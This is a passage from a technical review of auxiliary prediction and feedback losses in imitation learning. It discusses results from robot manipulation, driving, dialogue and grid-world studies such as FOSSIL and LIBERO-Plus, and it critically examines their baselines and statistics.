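Chen and colleagues suggest that these objectives favour whatever is visually prominent, while the right action often depends on small local details. In MAGICAL, turning the agent by a few degrees can change the correct action from left to right. In CoinRun, the background shifts quickly as the agent moves, and an encoder trained with the contrastive loss responded mainly to the background and much less to obstacles. In finger-spin, the background barely changes, so the same loss made the encoder attend to the moving objects.

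### Gains in particular settings since 2021

*Crossway Diffusion* (Li, Belagali and colleagues, 2023) added image reconstruction to a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. An auxiliary head, used only in training, reconstructs the current images and joint readings from an internal layer of the action generator. Over three seeds of 1,000 episodes each, success on the two-armed Transport task rose from 64.3% to 80.0% when the demonstrators varied in skill, and from 85.9% to 86.4% when all were skilled. On the other eight datasets the gain was at most 2.4 points, and on three of them it was zero. The one large gain suggests that the loss may help most when demonstrations are uneven in quality, but it comes from a single task.

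The choice of prediction target can matter more than the decision to add an auxiliary loss. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that receive a goal as well as the current state. In its mazes, no training trajectory covered more than four cells, but the test goals were further away, so the policy had to combine parts of different demonstrations. This mainly tests robustness to new tasks.

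They compared several losses, including self-prediction. Predicting one step ahead gave no average benefit across eight tasks: success was 26% with the loss and 26% without it. Their own version predicts k steps ahead, with k drawn at random so that

P(k) = (1 − γ)γ^(k−1).

The average horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, and γ = 0 gives ordinary one-step prediction. Long-range prediction raised average success to 35%, probably because it gives similar encodings to a distant goal and to places on the way there. A policy that has learned to reach one of those places can then set off in the right direction for the distant goal.

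The benefit was much smaller when the policy had to work from images. Average success on the three visual tasks was 34% for plain cloning and 37% with long-range prediction. One-step prediction, a contrastive loss and a loss based on reinforcement learning all did worse than plain cloning. Lawson and colleagues tried four loss weights for each auxiliary method in each environment and reported the best result, which gave these methods an advantage over plain cloning, which has no such weight to tune.

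### Auxiliary tasks and the number of demonstrations

In *An Empirical Study on Auxiliary Task Joint-Training for Diffusion Policy*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Luo (2026) tests whether auxiliary losses let a diffusion policy learn from fewer demonstrations. The two tasks were fitting a square nut onto a peg, with and without rendered shadows, and picking up and placing a can, with shadows and clutter.

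Besides reconstructing the image, the auxiliary heads marked the pixels of the objects in use (masks), located the points where the gripper grasps and releases (keypoints), or estimated how each pixel moves between two frames (optical flow). The table gives average success over the three settings.

| Demonstrations | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 79.8% | 90.3% | 94.3% | 97.7% |
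| Image reconstruction | 79.1% | 93.4% | 96.7% | 95.5% |
| Object masks | 78.4% | 93.6% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Optical flow | 79.9% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Keypoints | 64.4% | 80.9% | 91.4% | 89.7% |

Reconstruction and masks helped at 100 and 150 demonstrations but not at 50 or 200. In the shadowed nut task, reconstruction with 150 demonstrations reached 95.2%, slightly above the plain policy's 94.6% with 200. Luo attributes the lack of benefit at 50 to competing gradients, and at 200 to there being enough data for the policy to learn the relevant features from the action loss alone. These explanations are plausible, but every figure averages only two training seeds, so differences of one or two points mean little.

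Predicting optical flow or keypoints mostly hurt performance. The keypoint head often predicted the wrong location, and the arm then grasped in the wrong place. Predicting optical flow helped by at most 1.2 points in the can task, where the head learned to estimate the motion correctly.

An auxiliary loss could help or hurt depending on its weight. With 100 demonstrations of the shadowed nut task, the plain policy succeeded 80.8% of the time. Adding the mask loss at a weight of 0.2 lowered this to 75.8%, while a weight of 0.5 raised it to 86.8%. The reconstruction loss helped at both weights, but more at 0.2 (88.0%) than at 0.5 (84.0%). At the higher weight, the network reproduced the shadows more faithfully, much as the trunk in the earlier example encoded the room's brightness.

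Luo trained policies for a real robot arm on 20 or 30 demonstrations of a two-stage task with a cucumber and a tomato. The mask loss raised success from 55% to 65% with 20 demonstrations and from 70% to 80% with 30, while reconstruction lowered it to 40% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the mask loss led to two more successes in each case, and reconstruction led to three fewer with 20 demonstrations and five fewer with 30.

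None of these heads predicts the result of an action. Even the optical-flow head receives both frames, so it does not have to predict the second. Luo excluded next-observation prediction before the experiments, arguing that it makes the encoder use capacity on irrelevant pixels. Reconstruction has the same drawback but still helped in simulation with intermediate amounts of data, so next-observation prediction might also help. The thesis does not compare any of the losses with image augmentation.

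### Predicting a car's speed

An earlier driving study, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019), used an auxiliary loss to counter a specific shortcut. Its policies received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn right". In the demonstrations, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next moment, so the policy can learn that zero speed means no acceleration and may never start again after stopping at a red light. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and it is closely related to the brake-light example of de Haan and colleagues.

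To fix this, they added a second head that estimates the car's speed from the image features alone. The loss encourages the image network to represent cues such as free space ahead, curves and traffic lights, so that the policy depends less on the speed reading. They tested it in a simulator. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the car reached its destination in time without a collision. In each cell, the first figure is without the speed loss and the second with it. Retention is calculated here from their averages.

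| Traffic | Training conditions | New town and weather | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty roads | 92 → 97 | 66 → 90 | 72% → 93% |
| Regular | 72 → 83 | 54 → 56 | 75% → 67% |
| Dense | 28 → 42 | 13 → 24 | 46% → 57% |

Success rose in all six conditions, but retention fell in regular traffic, where the loss helped much more in the familiar town than in the new one. The dense-traffic result is uncertain because Codevilla and colleagues estimate that the random seed alone can change success in dense traffic by up to 42%, or 38% with a pretrained image network.

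Augmentation probably does not explain these gains, since they found that it mattered less on their data than in earlier driving studies. But they call the speed loss "not a final solution" because some cars still failed to restart. The loss makes better cues available, but the policy can still use the shortcut because the action head still receives the speed as an input.

### Image augmentation as an alternative

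Augmentation can remove a shortcut directly. In the earlier position-and-lamp example, a prediction loss could not stop the policy from copying the lamp. Suppose the engineer sets the lamp at random in every training example and keeps the expert's action as the label. A policy that uses only the lamp can then do no better than guess, with an average cloning loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while a policy that uses the position still reaches zero. But the engineer has to know in advance that the lamp is irrelevant, and a wrong assumption of this kind hurts performance, as rotation augmentation did on finger-spin.

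Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, tested this approach on robot policies facing new backgrounds and stray objects. They blended each training image x with an unrelated picture x₀:

x* = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x₀,

where M sets how much of the original survives at each pixel and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Random overlay uses M = 0.5 everywhere. Their own method, RoboSaGA, sets M from a saliency map, an estimate of how strongly each pixel affects the network's visual features. Pixels with a large effect stay mostly visible, while the unrelated picture largely replaces the rest.

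Zhuang and colleagues measure robustness by a gap in success rates. They take the rate that a policy trained with random cropping achieves in familiar scenes and subtract the rate that the policy under test achieves in changed scenes. The figures below are averages over three kinds of policy, including a diffusion policy, and over either four simulated tasks or one real task.

| Training | Gap in simulation | Gap on a real robot |
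|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| With random overlay | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| With RoboSaGA | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Adding random colour and brightness changes to the cropping reduced the simulated gap only to 0.55, so an augmented baseline can still be weak if the augmentation does not resemble the shift in the test.

The same experiments included an auxiliary loss called SODA, which trains the features of an overlaid image to match those of the original. The gap with SODA was 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.24 from training the policy directly on overlaid images. SODA does not predict consequences, so this is only indirect evidence about prediction losses, but it shows that an auxiliary loss may add little when simple augmentation already targets the right change.

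The gap is measured from a fixed baseline, whereas retention is measured from the policy's own undisturbed success. A method that also improves the policy in familiar scenes can therefore have a negative gap. With the simplest policy on the real robot, RoboSaGA had a gap of −0.08, although the policy retained about 91% of its undisturbed success. Random overlay can lower success in familiar scenes. With the same kind of policy in simulation, it reduced success on Transport from 49% to 37%. RoboSaGA reduced it only to 46%, but computing the saliency maps takes considerable time.

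Overlaying pictures cannot teach a policy to recover after a bad movement, since the recorded actions stay the same. *Action-view augmentation*, the method in *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories* (2026), changes both the actions and the camera views. It improved task success by 56% on average over training without augmentation, and it taught a real robot to avoid obstacles that the human demonstrations did not contain. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) instead teaches invariance by adding auxiliary losses for matching different views of a scene and for predicting the camera's position.

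### What a fair test needs

A fair test of an auxiliary loss needs four policies: cloning with and without augmentation, each with and without the loss. If no policy is trained with augmentation, the loss may produce a gain that augmentation would have given more simply. If every policy is trained with augmentation, the loss may help only by offsetting the harm from a badly chosen one. The augmentation should also suit the shift being tested. Random cropping, for example, does not suit a change of background.

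The baseline should get as much tuning as the new method. Suppose a researcher tries four weights for a loss that has no effect, and each measured success rate has an independent standard error of 3 points. The best of the four will then exceed the true rate by about 3 points on average. Choosing the weight on separate validation runs removes this bias, and training with several seeds reduces the noise that causes it.

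To show that any benefit comes from predicting consequences, researchers also need a control loss for reconstructing the current observation through a similar head, like the one Chen and colleagues used. They should measure success with and without the perturbation so that readers can calculate retention.

Comparisons should also control for extra data and labels. The random behaviour in MAGICAL was available only to the auxiliary objectives, and Luo's masks on the real robot required semi-automatic annotation. If a loss needs additional recordings or labels, the baseline should get additional demonstrations that took the same effort to collect.

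## Predicting feedback in a grid world: the FOSSIL experiments

McCallum and colleagues trained a grid-world agent on demonstrations that contained many mistakes and gave it comments on those mistakes. In some versions, they also trained the agent to predict the next comment. The comments raised success on unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape from about 15% to almost 70%. Learning to predict them added about one percentage point on average, though it seemed to help more when something went wrong during a mission. The idea of learning from a comment by predicting it comes from earlier research on dialogue.

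### Forward prediction in dialogue

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) studied a learner that answers a teacher's questions about short stories. In one story Mary travels to the kitchen, and the teacher asks where she is. If the recorded answer is "bedroom", the teacher replies that the answer is "kitchen". A network that imitates such dialogues copies the wrong answers along with the right ones. Weston instead trained the network to predict the teacher's reply, a method called forward prediction.

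The network turns the question and story into a vector u and gives each candidate answer y_i a probability p_i, which depends on how well u matches the answer's embedding Ay_i. For forward prediction, Weston added layers on top that receive

o = Σ_i p_i (Ay_i + β·1(a = y_i)),

where a is the answer recorded in the dialogue, 1(a = y_i) equals 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest, and β is a learned vector that marks it. The sum therefore contains β in proportion to the probability that the network itself gives to the recorded answer. Suppose it gives "kitchen" 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.02. Then o contains 0.9β if the recorded answer was "kitchen" and 0.02β if it was "bedroom", which lets the added layers predict whether the teacher will approve. They can do this reliably only if the network scores the correct answer highly, so training on the teacher's replies also improves the answers. After training,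 Weston removed the added layers and used the original network to answer questions.

The table gives accuracy on new questions after training on 1,000 questions. Except in the first row, only 10% of the recorded answers were correct.

| Training dialogues | Imitation | Imitation of rewarded answers only | Forward prediction | Forward prediction and rewarded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers, no replies | 100% | 100% | 30% | 99% |
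| "Yes" or "no" replies, with rewards | 28% | 92% | 54% | 92% |
| Corrections, with rewards | 37% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Corrections, no rewards | 34% | 22% | 98% | 99% |

With corrections but no rewards, forward prediction reached 98% accuracy even though nine out of ten recorded answers were wrong. But the method depends on the mistakes being varied. In a version with "yes" or "no" replies and half the answers correct, it reached 93% when the wrong answers were random, but only 68% when about half of the wrong answers were the word "bathroom". *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), a follow-up on learning during live conversation, found that if one kind of reply dominates the feedback, the learner can end up giving the same output for every input. The remedy was to balance the kinds of reply in training.

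*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) applied feedback prediction to a chatbot that talked with paid crowdworkers. When a user seemed dissatisfied, the chatbot asked what it should have said, and the user's answer became a prediction target. The model's input stopped just before the chatbot's poor reply, so the model had to predict the feedback without seeing the reply that prompted it. In a sample of 200 comments, 53% were replies the chatbot could have used word for word, so for about half the examples, predicting the feedback was almost the same task as imitating a good reply.

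The gains were larger when the chatbot had less ordinary training data. With 20,000 examples of human conversation, adding 60,000 feedback examples raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 from 30.3% to 37.8%. With 131,000 examples of human conversation, it raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 45.8%. Adding 60,000 ordinary examples from the chatbot's own conversations instead raised accuracy less, to 35.4% and 45.0%. Hancock and colleagues suggest that the feedback examples were more useful because each one addressed a mistake the chatbot had made.

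### Demonstrations with mistakes

FOSSIL extends feedback prediction from conversation to physical tasks in a very simple simulated world. McCallum and colleagues built BabyAI-XGen by modifying BabyAI, a grid world for testing whether agents can follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key". The agent sees an image of the part of the grid in front of it and has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, and toggle, which opens doors.

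BabyAI places the objects first and then samples a mission to suit them, so a level meant to test location words may include missions that an agent can solve without understanding those words. BabyAI-XGen samples the mission first and builds the scene around it. It also lets researchers exclude particular things, such as yellow balls, from training and then test the agent on them.

A planning program supplied the demonstrations. For each task, one dataset contained about 12,000 of the planner's paths, and another contained about 4,000 of those paths plus 8,000 with mistakes. To create the mistakes, McCallum and colleagues swapped the planner's action for a random one with probability ρ (0.5 or 0.75) and let the planner continue from wherever the agent ended up. The random action sometimes matches the planner's choice, so the recorded action differs from that choice in about 42% of steps at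 ρ = 0.5 and 62.5% at ρ = 0.75.

These random actions are also labels that the policy learns to copy. Even at ρ = 0.75, the planner's action remains the most common label in any situation, at 37.5% versus 12.5% for each alternative, so a policy that always took the most likely action could still behave well.

The simulator uses rules to generate comments on two kinds of event: the agent picking up or placing an object, and an action that has no effect. The same events determine the rewards, which allows a fair comparison between comments and numeric rewards. The agent receives 1/n for each of a mission's n subgoals and −0.01 for each action that has no effect. In a preliminary test, adding a reward only at the end of a mission raised the success rate from 12.7% to 13.7%, while the more frequent rewards raised it to 69.5%.

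### The policy and its prediction head

The policy is a Transformer with about 90 million parameters and no pretraining. It reads the episode so far as a sequence that starts with the mission instruction. Each time step t then adds up to four items in a fixed order: the reward still to be earned r_t, the latest comment f_t, the current image o_t and the action a_t. The frozen sentence encoder, Sentence-BERT, turns each comment into a vector of 768 numbers. A small image network, trained together with the policy, turns each image into a vector.

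McCallum and colleagues trained versions that read rewards, comments, both or neither. In some of them a second head also predicts the next comment's vector, with the loss

L_f = MSE(P_f(h_t), f_{t+1}),

where h_t is the Transformer's hidden state at step t, P_f is the prediction head and MSE is the mean squared error. Models that read only rewards predict the next reward value instead. The policy never receives these predictions as input.

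The two losses differ greatly in scale. If the sentence vectors have length 1, the mean squared error between any two of them is at most 4/768, or about 0.005, while guessing evenly among six actions gives an action loss of ln 6 ≈ 1.79. If the two losses were simply added, the prediction loss would hardly affect training. The learned loss weights can correct for this, but McCallum and colleagues do not give the exact formula or the final values, so it is unclear how much the prediction loss affected training.

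It is also unclear whether the prediction head sees the action just taken. The comment f_{t+1} is a response to a_t, so predicting the action's consequence requires knowing a_t. But the published equations give the same h_t to both heads, and neither of the two natural readings works well:

- If h_t comes from the position of a_t, the prediction head sees the action, but the action head has to choose a_{t+1} before the policy has seen the image o_{t+1}.
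- If h_t comes from the position of o_t, the action head works normally, but the prediction head does not know which action the comment will be about.

The actual program may avoid the problem by reading the two heads' inputs from different positions, but the paper does not describe this.

A head that did not see the action could learn only what usually happens to this demonstrator in this kind of situation. With ρ = 0.5, the demonstrator takes the planner's action about 58% of the time and each of the other five about 8%. Squared error would push the forecast towards an average of the comments on all six actions, weighted by those probabilities. Learning to make this forecast may still improve the trunk, as predicting feedback without the action improved the chatbot, but the head would not learn what each action does.

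In FOSSIL, the prediction loss can affect the action only through the shared trunk, whereas in Weston's dialogue network the forecast depends on the answer probabilities, so the loss trains those probabilities directly.

### Reading comments helped more than predicting them

The table gives success rates in percent for models trained on the data with mistakes, averaged over five random seeds and 128 missions per test task. The first figure in each pair is without feedback prediction and the second is with it.

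| Test | No feedback | Rewards | Comments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour-shape pair | 15.1 | 69.6 → 69.4 | 68.0 → 69.7 | 70.3 → 71.7 |
| New colour | 14.1 | 68.0 → 68.8 | 66.5 → 69.1 | 66.6 → 68.6 |
| New location word | 2.8 | 19.7 → 21.3 | 13.8 → 14.6 | 17.7 → 20.3 |
| Longer instruction sequence | 44.4 | 69.8 → 71.9 | 59.1 → 66.1 | 67.3 → 69.5 |
| Larger maze | 75.1 | 80.6 → 80.0 | 80.9 → 79.2 | 78.0 → 78.5 |
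| More obstacles | 83.1 | 87.3 → 85.6 | 88.3 → 85.9 | 83.9 → 81.6 |
| Average | 39.1 | 65.8 → 66.2 | 62.8 → 64.1 | 64.0 → 65.0 |

Training on mistakes without feedback did not help with new colour-shape pairs. That model succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 16.9% for a model trained only on the planner's paths. Adding comments raised success to 68.0%, and rewards did about as well. Mistakes without feedback did help with longer instruction sequences, raising success from 10.0% to 44.4%. In the maze and obstacle tests, the model without feedback already did well, and comments added only 5 to 6 points.

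Feedback also reduced the need for the planner's paths. When the training data contained only paths with mistakes, success fell from 68.0% to 61.2% with comments and from 70.3% to 65.6% with both kinds of feedback. None of the models in this comparison predicted feedback.

Some of the large gain from comments may come from receiving them during the test. The models that read feedback in training also read it while acting, and the rules that generate it use information about which object is the goal. An agent could in principle pick up one object after another until a comment confirmed the right one. McCallum and colleagues checked for this by ending a mission as soon as the agent picked up a wrong object. The models with feedback did about as well as before, while the success rate of the model without it fell to 65% of its original value. So the models with feedback were not relying on trial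 and error, at least on familiar kinds of mission. They still needed the comments, because their success collapsed when the comments stopped.

Prediction had a much smaller effect. For the models that read comments, it raised average success by 1.3 points. Almost all of this came from instruction sequences, where success rose by 7.0 points, while the average change in the other five tests was 0.2 points. McCallum and colleagues note that comments, unlike rewards, indicate whether the agent has finished a subgoal or the whole task. Predicting comments might therefore help the network track which steps remain, which matters most in longer sequences. Consistent with this, prediction reduced the number of missions that agents only partly completed.

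Most of the smaller differences could be chance. The sequence test used two tasks, so each figure comes from 1,280 missions. The difference between two such figures has a standard error of about 1.9 points from sampling alone, and differences between training seeds add to it. The gain of 7.0 points is much larger than that. With more obstacles, prediction lowered success for all three kinds of feedback, by 1.7 to 2.4 points. Each loss is small, but the fact that all three were losses suggests that prediction did not help in that test.

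Prediction did not clearly reduce the need for data either. With a quarter of the training data, predicting feedback raised success on new colour-shape pairs by 1.4 points for rewards and 1.3 for comments, but lowered it by 3.5 for both together. Prediction made successful routes slightly shorter in every case. With comments, the average fell from 241% to 234% of the planner's path length. Each average includes only the missions that model completed, so the two may cover different missions.

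The FOSSIL experiments did not include a policy that learns to predict feedback but never receives it. This would be the purest test of feedback prediction as an auxiliary loss, because the policy would not need a commentator when deployed.

### Sticky actions

To imitate a hardware fault, McCallum and colleagues used sticky actions, in which the environment sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action:

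executed action = a_t with probability 1 − ζ, or a_{t−1} with probability ζ.

Sticky actions change what the agent does but leave its observations accurate. Suppose the agent is walking along a corridor and chooses to turn left at a doorway, but the environment repeats its previous action and moves it forward. The next image correctly shows the agent past the doorway, and it has to recover from that unplanned position.

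The disturbance is milder than ζ implies, because repeating an action changes nothing if the agent would have chosen it again anyway. The disturbance therefore affects a policy that walks in long straight lines less often than one that turns frequently.

All the models trained on mistakes had many examples of recovery from wrong actions in their training data, but the one without feedback was affected most, retaining less than 70% of its undisturbed success. The model that read and predicted comments retained 75%, and the one that also read rewards retained 78%. McCallum and colleagues argue that prediction was essential for the comment model because it let the policy anticipate the result of an action it had not chosen. That explanation assumes that the prediction head receives the executed action, which the equations do not specify.

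The reward models also retained about 75%, whether or not they predicted anything, which suggests a simpler explanation. A reward model receives the amount of total reward remaining at every step, so it always has a rough measure of progress. Comments arrive only after certain events, but learning to predict the next one may have taught the comment model to track its progress between them. If so, prediction gave the comment model a measure of progress that the reward models already had, which would also explain why prediction didn't help them. The agents received feedback throughout this test, so it does not show how well they would recover without it.

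### Missing and misleading comments

McCallum and colleagues had the network predict feedback so that it would represent actions more robustly and have an internal model of consequences to use when no feedback was available. Withholding the comments directly tests the second aim.

The models that read only comments failed this test, including the one trained to predict them. Their success collapsed when comments were missing, and also when they received random English sentences at random times. McCallum and colleagues find the collapse partly encouraging because it suggests that the policies use the comments. But it also shows that the model trained to predict comments still needed to receive them. This is not surprising, since the policy never receives its own predictions and was never trained to act without real comments.

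The model that read both comments and rewards and predicted comments did much better, retaining 70–80% of its original success rate. Reading both without prediction gave no clear benefit, and neither did predicting comments without reading rewards. However, this model still received rewards when the comments were missing. The same events trigger both, so it still had a numerical signal that something had gone right or wrong. Perhaps learning to predict comments from a history that included rewards taught the network to connect the two, so that the rewards could substitute for the comments. A test that withheld both would show whether the model can manage without outside feedback.

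### Predicting the next image

McCallum and colleagues also trained a model that had no other feedback to predict the vector its image network would produce for the next image. Its success rate was 14.4%, compared with 14.1% without the extra loss.

They suggest that the grid world is poorly suited to this target. Moving forward or picking something up changes at most two cells of the image, about 3% of an 8×8 room, so most of the next image is a copy of the current one. Turning, however, makes whole areas appear or disappear at once, and the agent cannot know what is in an area it hasn't seen. A more realistic first-person view with smaller movements might give the network more to learn.

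The design of the loss may also have contributed. The target vector comes from an image network that is still learning, so this is a form of self-prediction. As published, the loss shows no step that blocks the gradient through the target to prevent collapse. The baseline also failed about six missions out of seven, and whatever held it back may have mattered more than how well it represented the next image. Adding the same loss to a model that also received comments would have been a better test.

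### The supposed internal model

FOSSIL is of interest largely because predicting feedback may give an agent an internal model of consequences, but the only evidence for such a model is behavioural. McCallum and colleagues did not probe the network's activations for information such as whether the cell ahead is blocked or a subgoal is complete, or test whether feedback prediction makes this information easier to read. Showing that the action head uses the information would also require altering it inside the network and checking that the agent's actions change to match.

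The policy's size is less of a concern within this grid world. Success with comments rose from 60.9% to 67.6% when the network grew from about 10 to 30 million parameters, but barely changed at 90 million. A pretrained model might use comments differently, because it would already have learned the words' meanings in pretraining. Researchers have since trained language agents built on pretrained models to predict the results of their actions, but the prediction targets are mostly an environment's replies rather than a teacher's comments.

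### Comments from rules and comments from models

FOSSIL's comments are always correct because rules with access to the full grid generate them. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method with less accurate comments. Some of its tasks use simulated robot arms, and the method learns from a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. For each recorded action, rules generate a sentence on the agent's progress, the quality of the action and how to correct the movement.

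Their method connects the comment to the action more directly than FOSSIL does. They first train a small language model, the captioner, to write the right comment for a given state and action, and then freeze it. While the policy trains, the captioner receives the action the policy proposes. The auxiliary loss is

L_LC = max(0, L_CE(policy's action) − L_CE(expert's action)),

where L_CE measures how badly the captioner predicts the comment on the expert's action. The loss is positive when the policy's actions make those comments less likely than the expert's own actions do. Its gradient then passes through the frozen captioner into the policy's action, so the policy learns to act in a way that would earn the expert's comment. As with a discarded prediction head, the policy runs without the captioner after training.

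In a task where a robot arm puts a lid on a box, this loss raised the success rate of a simple cloned policy from 54.8% to 80.4%. Shuffling the comments so that they no longer matched the actions reduced it to 55.6%. The gain therefore depended on the content of the comments, not just on the extra data or the added loss. But the benefit varied widely across the eight tasks and was less than one point in several.

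Comments written by o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can interpret images, gave only 55.2%, no better than shuffled ones. They matched the rule-based comments on progress 51.8% of the time, but on how to correct the movement only 18.8% of the time. A larger captioner raised the simple policy to 61.6%. With a diffusion policy, the larger captioner reached 71.2%, slightly above the 69.2% from rule-based comments and a smaller captioner.

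The wording may not be essential. When Yang and colleagues replaced the sentences with fixed categories carrying the same information, the simple policy reached 82.0%, though with more variation between seeds. With only a single reward, it reached 63.6%. In FOSSIL, by contrast, rewards did about as well as comments, perhaps because a comment such as "you picked up the wrong object" gives an agent in a grid world little more information than a low score would. A robot arm, however, can miss in many directions, and a score does not indicate which way to move.

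## Robot policies trained with and without future prediction

The FOSSIL agent learned from scratch in a grid world. Many robot policies instead start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and learn to output arm movements. These are called vision-language-action models (VLAs). Because they start with useful visual features, a prediction loss may add less.

Ma and colleagues trained one such policy with and without a loss for predicting features of future camera images. With the prediction head deleted after training, the loss raised success from 96.7% to 98.6% on ordinary tasks and from 71.8% to 74.1% on altered versions of them. It helped with moved cameras and noisy images but not with unfamiliar arm positions. The same loss harmed a policy that already had robot pretraining.

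### One baseline and four designs

The baseline joins Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters, to an action head that is itself a 28-layer Transformer. The action head reads the vision-language model's activations at every layer and outputs eight movements at a time. It learns by flow matching. Training mixes the demonstrated movements a₁ with random noise a₀ to get a_τ = τa₁ + (1 − τ)a₀, where τ lies between 0 and 1, and minimises

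L_action = E‖v_θ(a_τ, τ, c) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²,

where v_θ is the action head's output and c is what it reads from the vision-language model. To act, the policy starts from noise and follows v_θ in four steps to a set of movements.

The prediction loss compares the policy's prediction ẑ with features z, which a frozen image encoder extracts from the frames 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead. The default encoder is DINOv3, which was trained on unlabeled images. The loss is again 1 − cos(ẑ, z), with weight λ = 0.1.

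Ma and colleagues compare four designs, which differ in where ẑ comes from and in what the action head can read:

- *Implicit Future Alignment* passes the image activations from layer 18 of the vision-language model through a small prediction head. The action head reads exactly what it reads in the baseline.
- *Explicit Future Query* adds 16 learned tokens to the vision-language model's input. The loss trains these tokens to carry information about the future, and the action head reads them too.
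- *MoT Future Expert* runs a separate 28-layer Transformer beside the vision-language model. It starts from DINOv3 features of the current image and refines them into a forecast, while the action head reads its activations at every layer.
- *External World Predictor* also starts from current DINOv3 features, but the action head reads only the finished forecast.

Only alignment is strictly an auxiliary loss. It adds about 5% to the training time, and a decision takes 103 milliseconds with or without it. The other designs give the action head extra inputs at run time, which could help for reasons unrelated to prediction. The future expert also slows each decision to 136 milliseconds.

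None of the four predictors receives the robot's action, so they can learn only what usually comes next in a successful demonstration.

### What LIBERO-Plus changes

LIBERO's 40 tasks fall into four groups of ten, which emphasise spatial relations, object types, goals and long sequences. Fei and colleagues altered these tasks in seven ways to make LIBERO-Plus. Ma and colleagues trained their policies only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, so none of the alterations appeared in their training data.

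| Change | What differs from the demonstrations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance (up to twice the original), position around the scene, or direction (by 2° to 10°) | 1,599 |
| Robot | Starting joint angles of the arm | 1,550 |
| Language | Longer, indirect or distracting instructions | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Texture of the room or work surface | 1,076 |
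| Noise | Blur, fog or distortion as if through textured glass | 1,601 |
| Layout | Stray objects added or the target moved | 1,525 |

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidate tasks and removed those that all or most of their test models could solve. Scores on the remaining 10,030 therefore exaggerate how much a typical change lowers performance, although every policy in a comparison faces the same tasks.

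Most of the seven categories of change test robustness to altered inputs. The robot category comes closest to testing recovery from a mistake, because the arm starts in a position that appears in no demonstration. No category alters the actions that the arm executes.

### Gains on cameras and noise, but not on starting positions

The table gives success rates in percent. The last row divides the LIBERO-Plus score by the LIBERO score.

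| | Baseline | Alignment | Future query | Future expert | External predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.7 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera | 48.2 | 58.0 | 54.4 | 59.7 | 55.7 |
| Robot | 51.4 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 53.5 | 46.8 |
| Language | 91.4 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| Light | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| Background | 92.9 | 93.5 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Noise | 65.3 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
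| Layout | 71.3 | 73.9 | 69.5 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| All LIBERO-Plus | 71.8 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 74.7 |
| Retention | 74.3 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 76.1 |

Alignment gained 9.8 points on moved cameras and 6.5 on noisy images. With about 1,600 tasks in each category, the difference between two policies has a standard error of less than 2 points, so sampling error cannot explain either gain. The overall result also held when Ma and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. Mean success on LIBERO-Plus was 71.4% for the baseline, 74.2% for alignment and 76.4% for the future expert.

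Alignment lost 1.7 points on starting positions, 1.9 on reworded instructions and 1.4 on lighting. Each loss is small enough to be chance, but the loss on instructions may be real. Ma and colleagues also tried alignment with five other prediction targets, and it scored below the baseline on reworded instructions with all five. They suggest that predicting images interferes with what the vision-language model learned about language. But all these comparisons use the same baseline run, so a baseline that scored high by chance would produce the same pattern.

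The result on starting positions is the most direct evidence on whether the policy has a useful model of consequences. Such a model should help when the arm starts somewhere new, but alignment did not help there, and the external predictor lowered the score by 4.6 points. Even the future expert raised it by only 2.1 points, little more than the standard error. These results would be expected if the predictors have learned how expert demonstrations unfold, since the demonstrations do not cover unfamiliar starting positions.

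Retention rose by less than a point with alignment. If it had stayed at the baseline's 74.3%, alignment's better LIBERO score alone would have brought the LIBERO-Plus score to 73.2%. So about 1.4 points of the 2.3-point gain on LIBERO-Plus came from a policy that was better in general, and 0.9 from losing less under the changes. For the future expert, 0.9 points came from the general improvement and 3.5 from losing less under the changes.

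This split is only rough because the baseline already solves nearly all of LIBERO. A generally better policy can gain at most 3.3 points there, and any further improvement will look like better retention. Most of alignment's gain on LIBERO came from the long tasks, where the baseline had the most room to improve. Success on those tasks rose from 92.8% to 98.2%.

Other changes to a policy can matter much more than this loss. Fei and colleagues tested two versions of OpenVLA-OFT on the camera changes. The version with a second camera on the wrist succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a version without one. They also replayed recorded actions in altered scenes, kept over 20,000 successful recordings and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its camera score from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new scenes contained the same kinds of change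 as the test, as in the targeted augmentation of Zhuang and colleagues. Ma and colleagues did not compare their loss with augmentation.

### Whether the target has to be in the future

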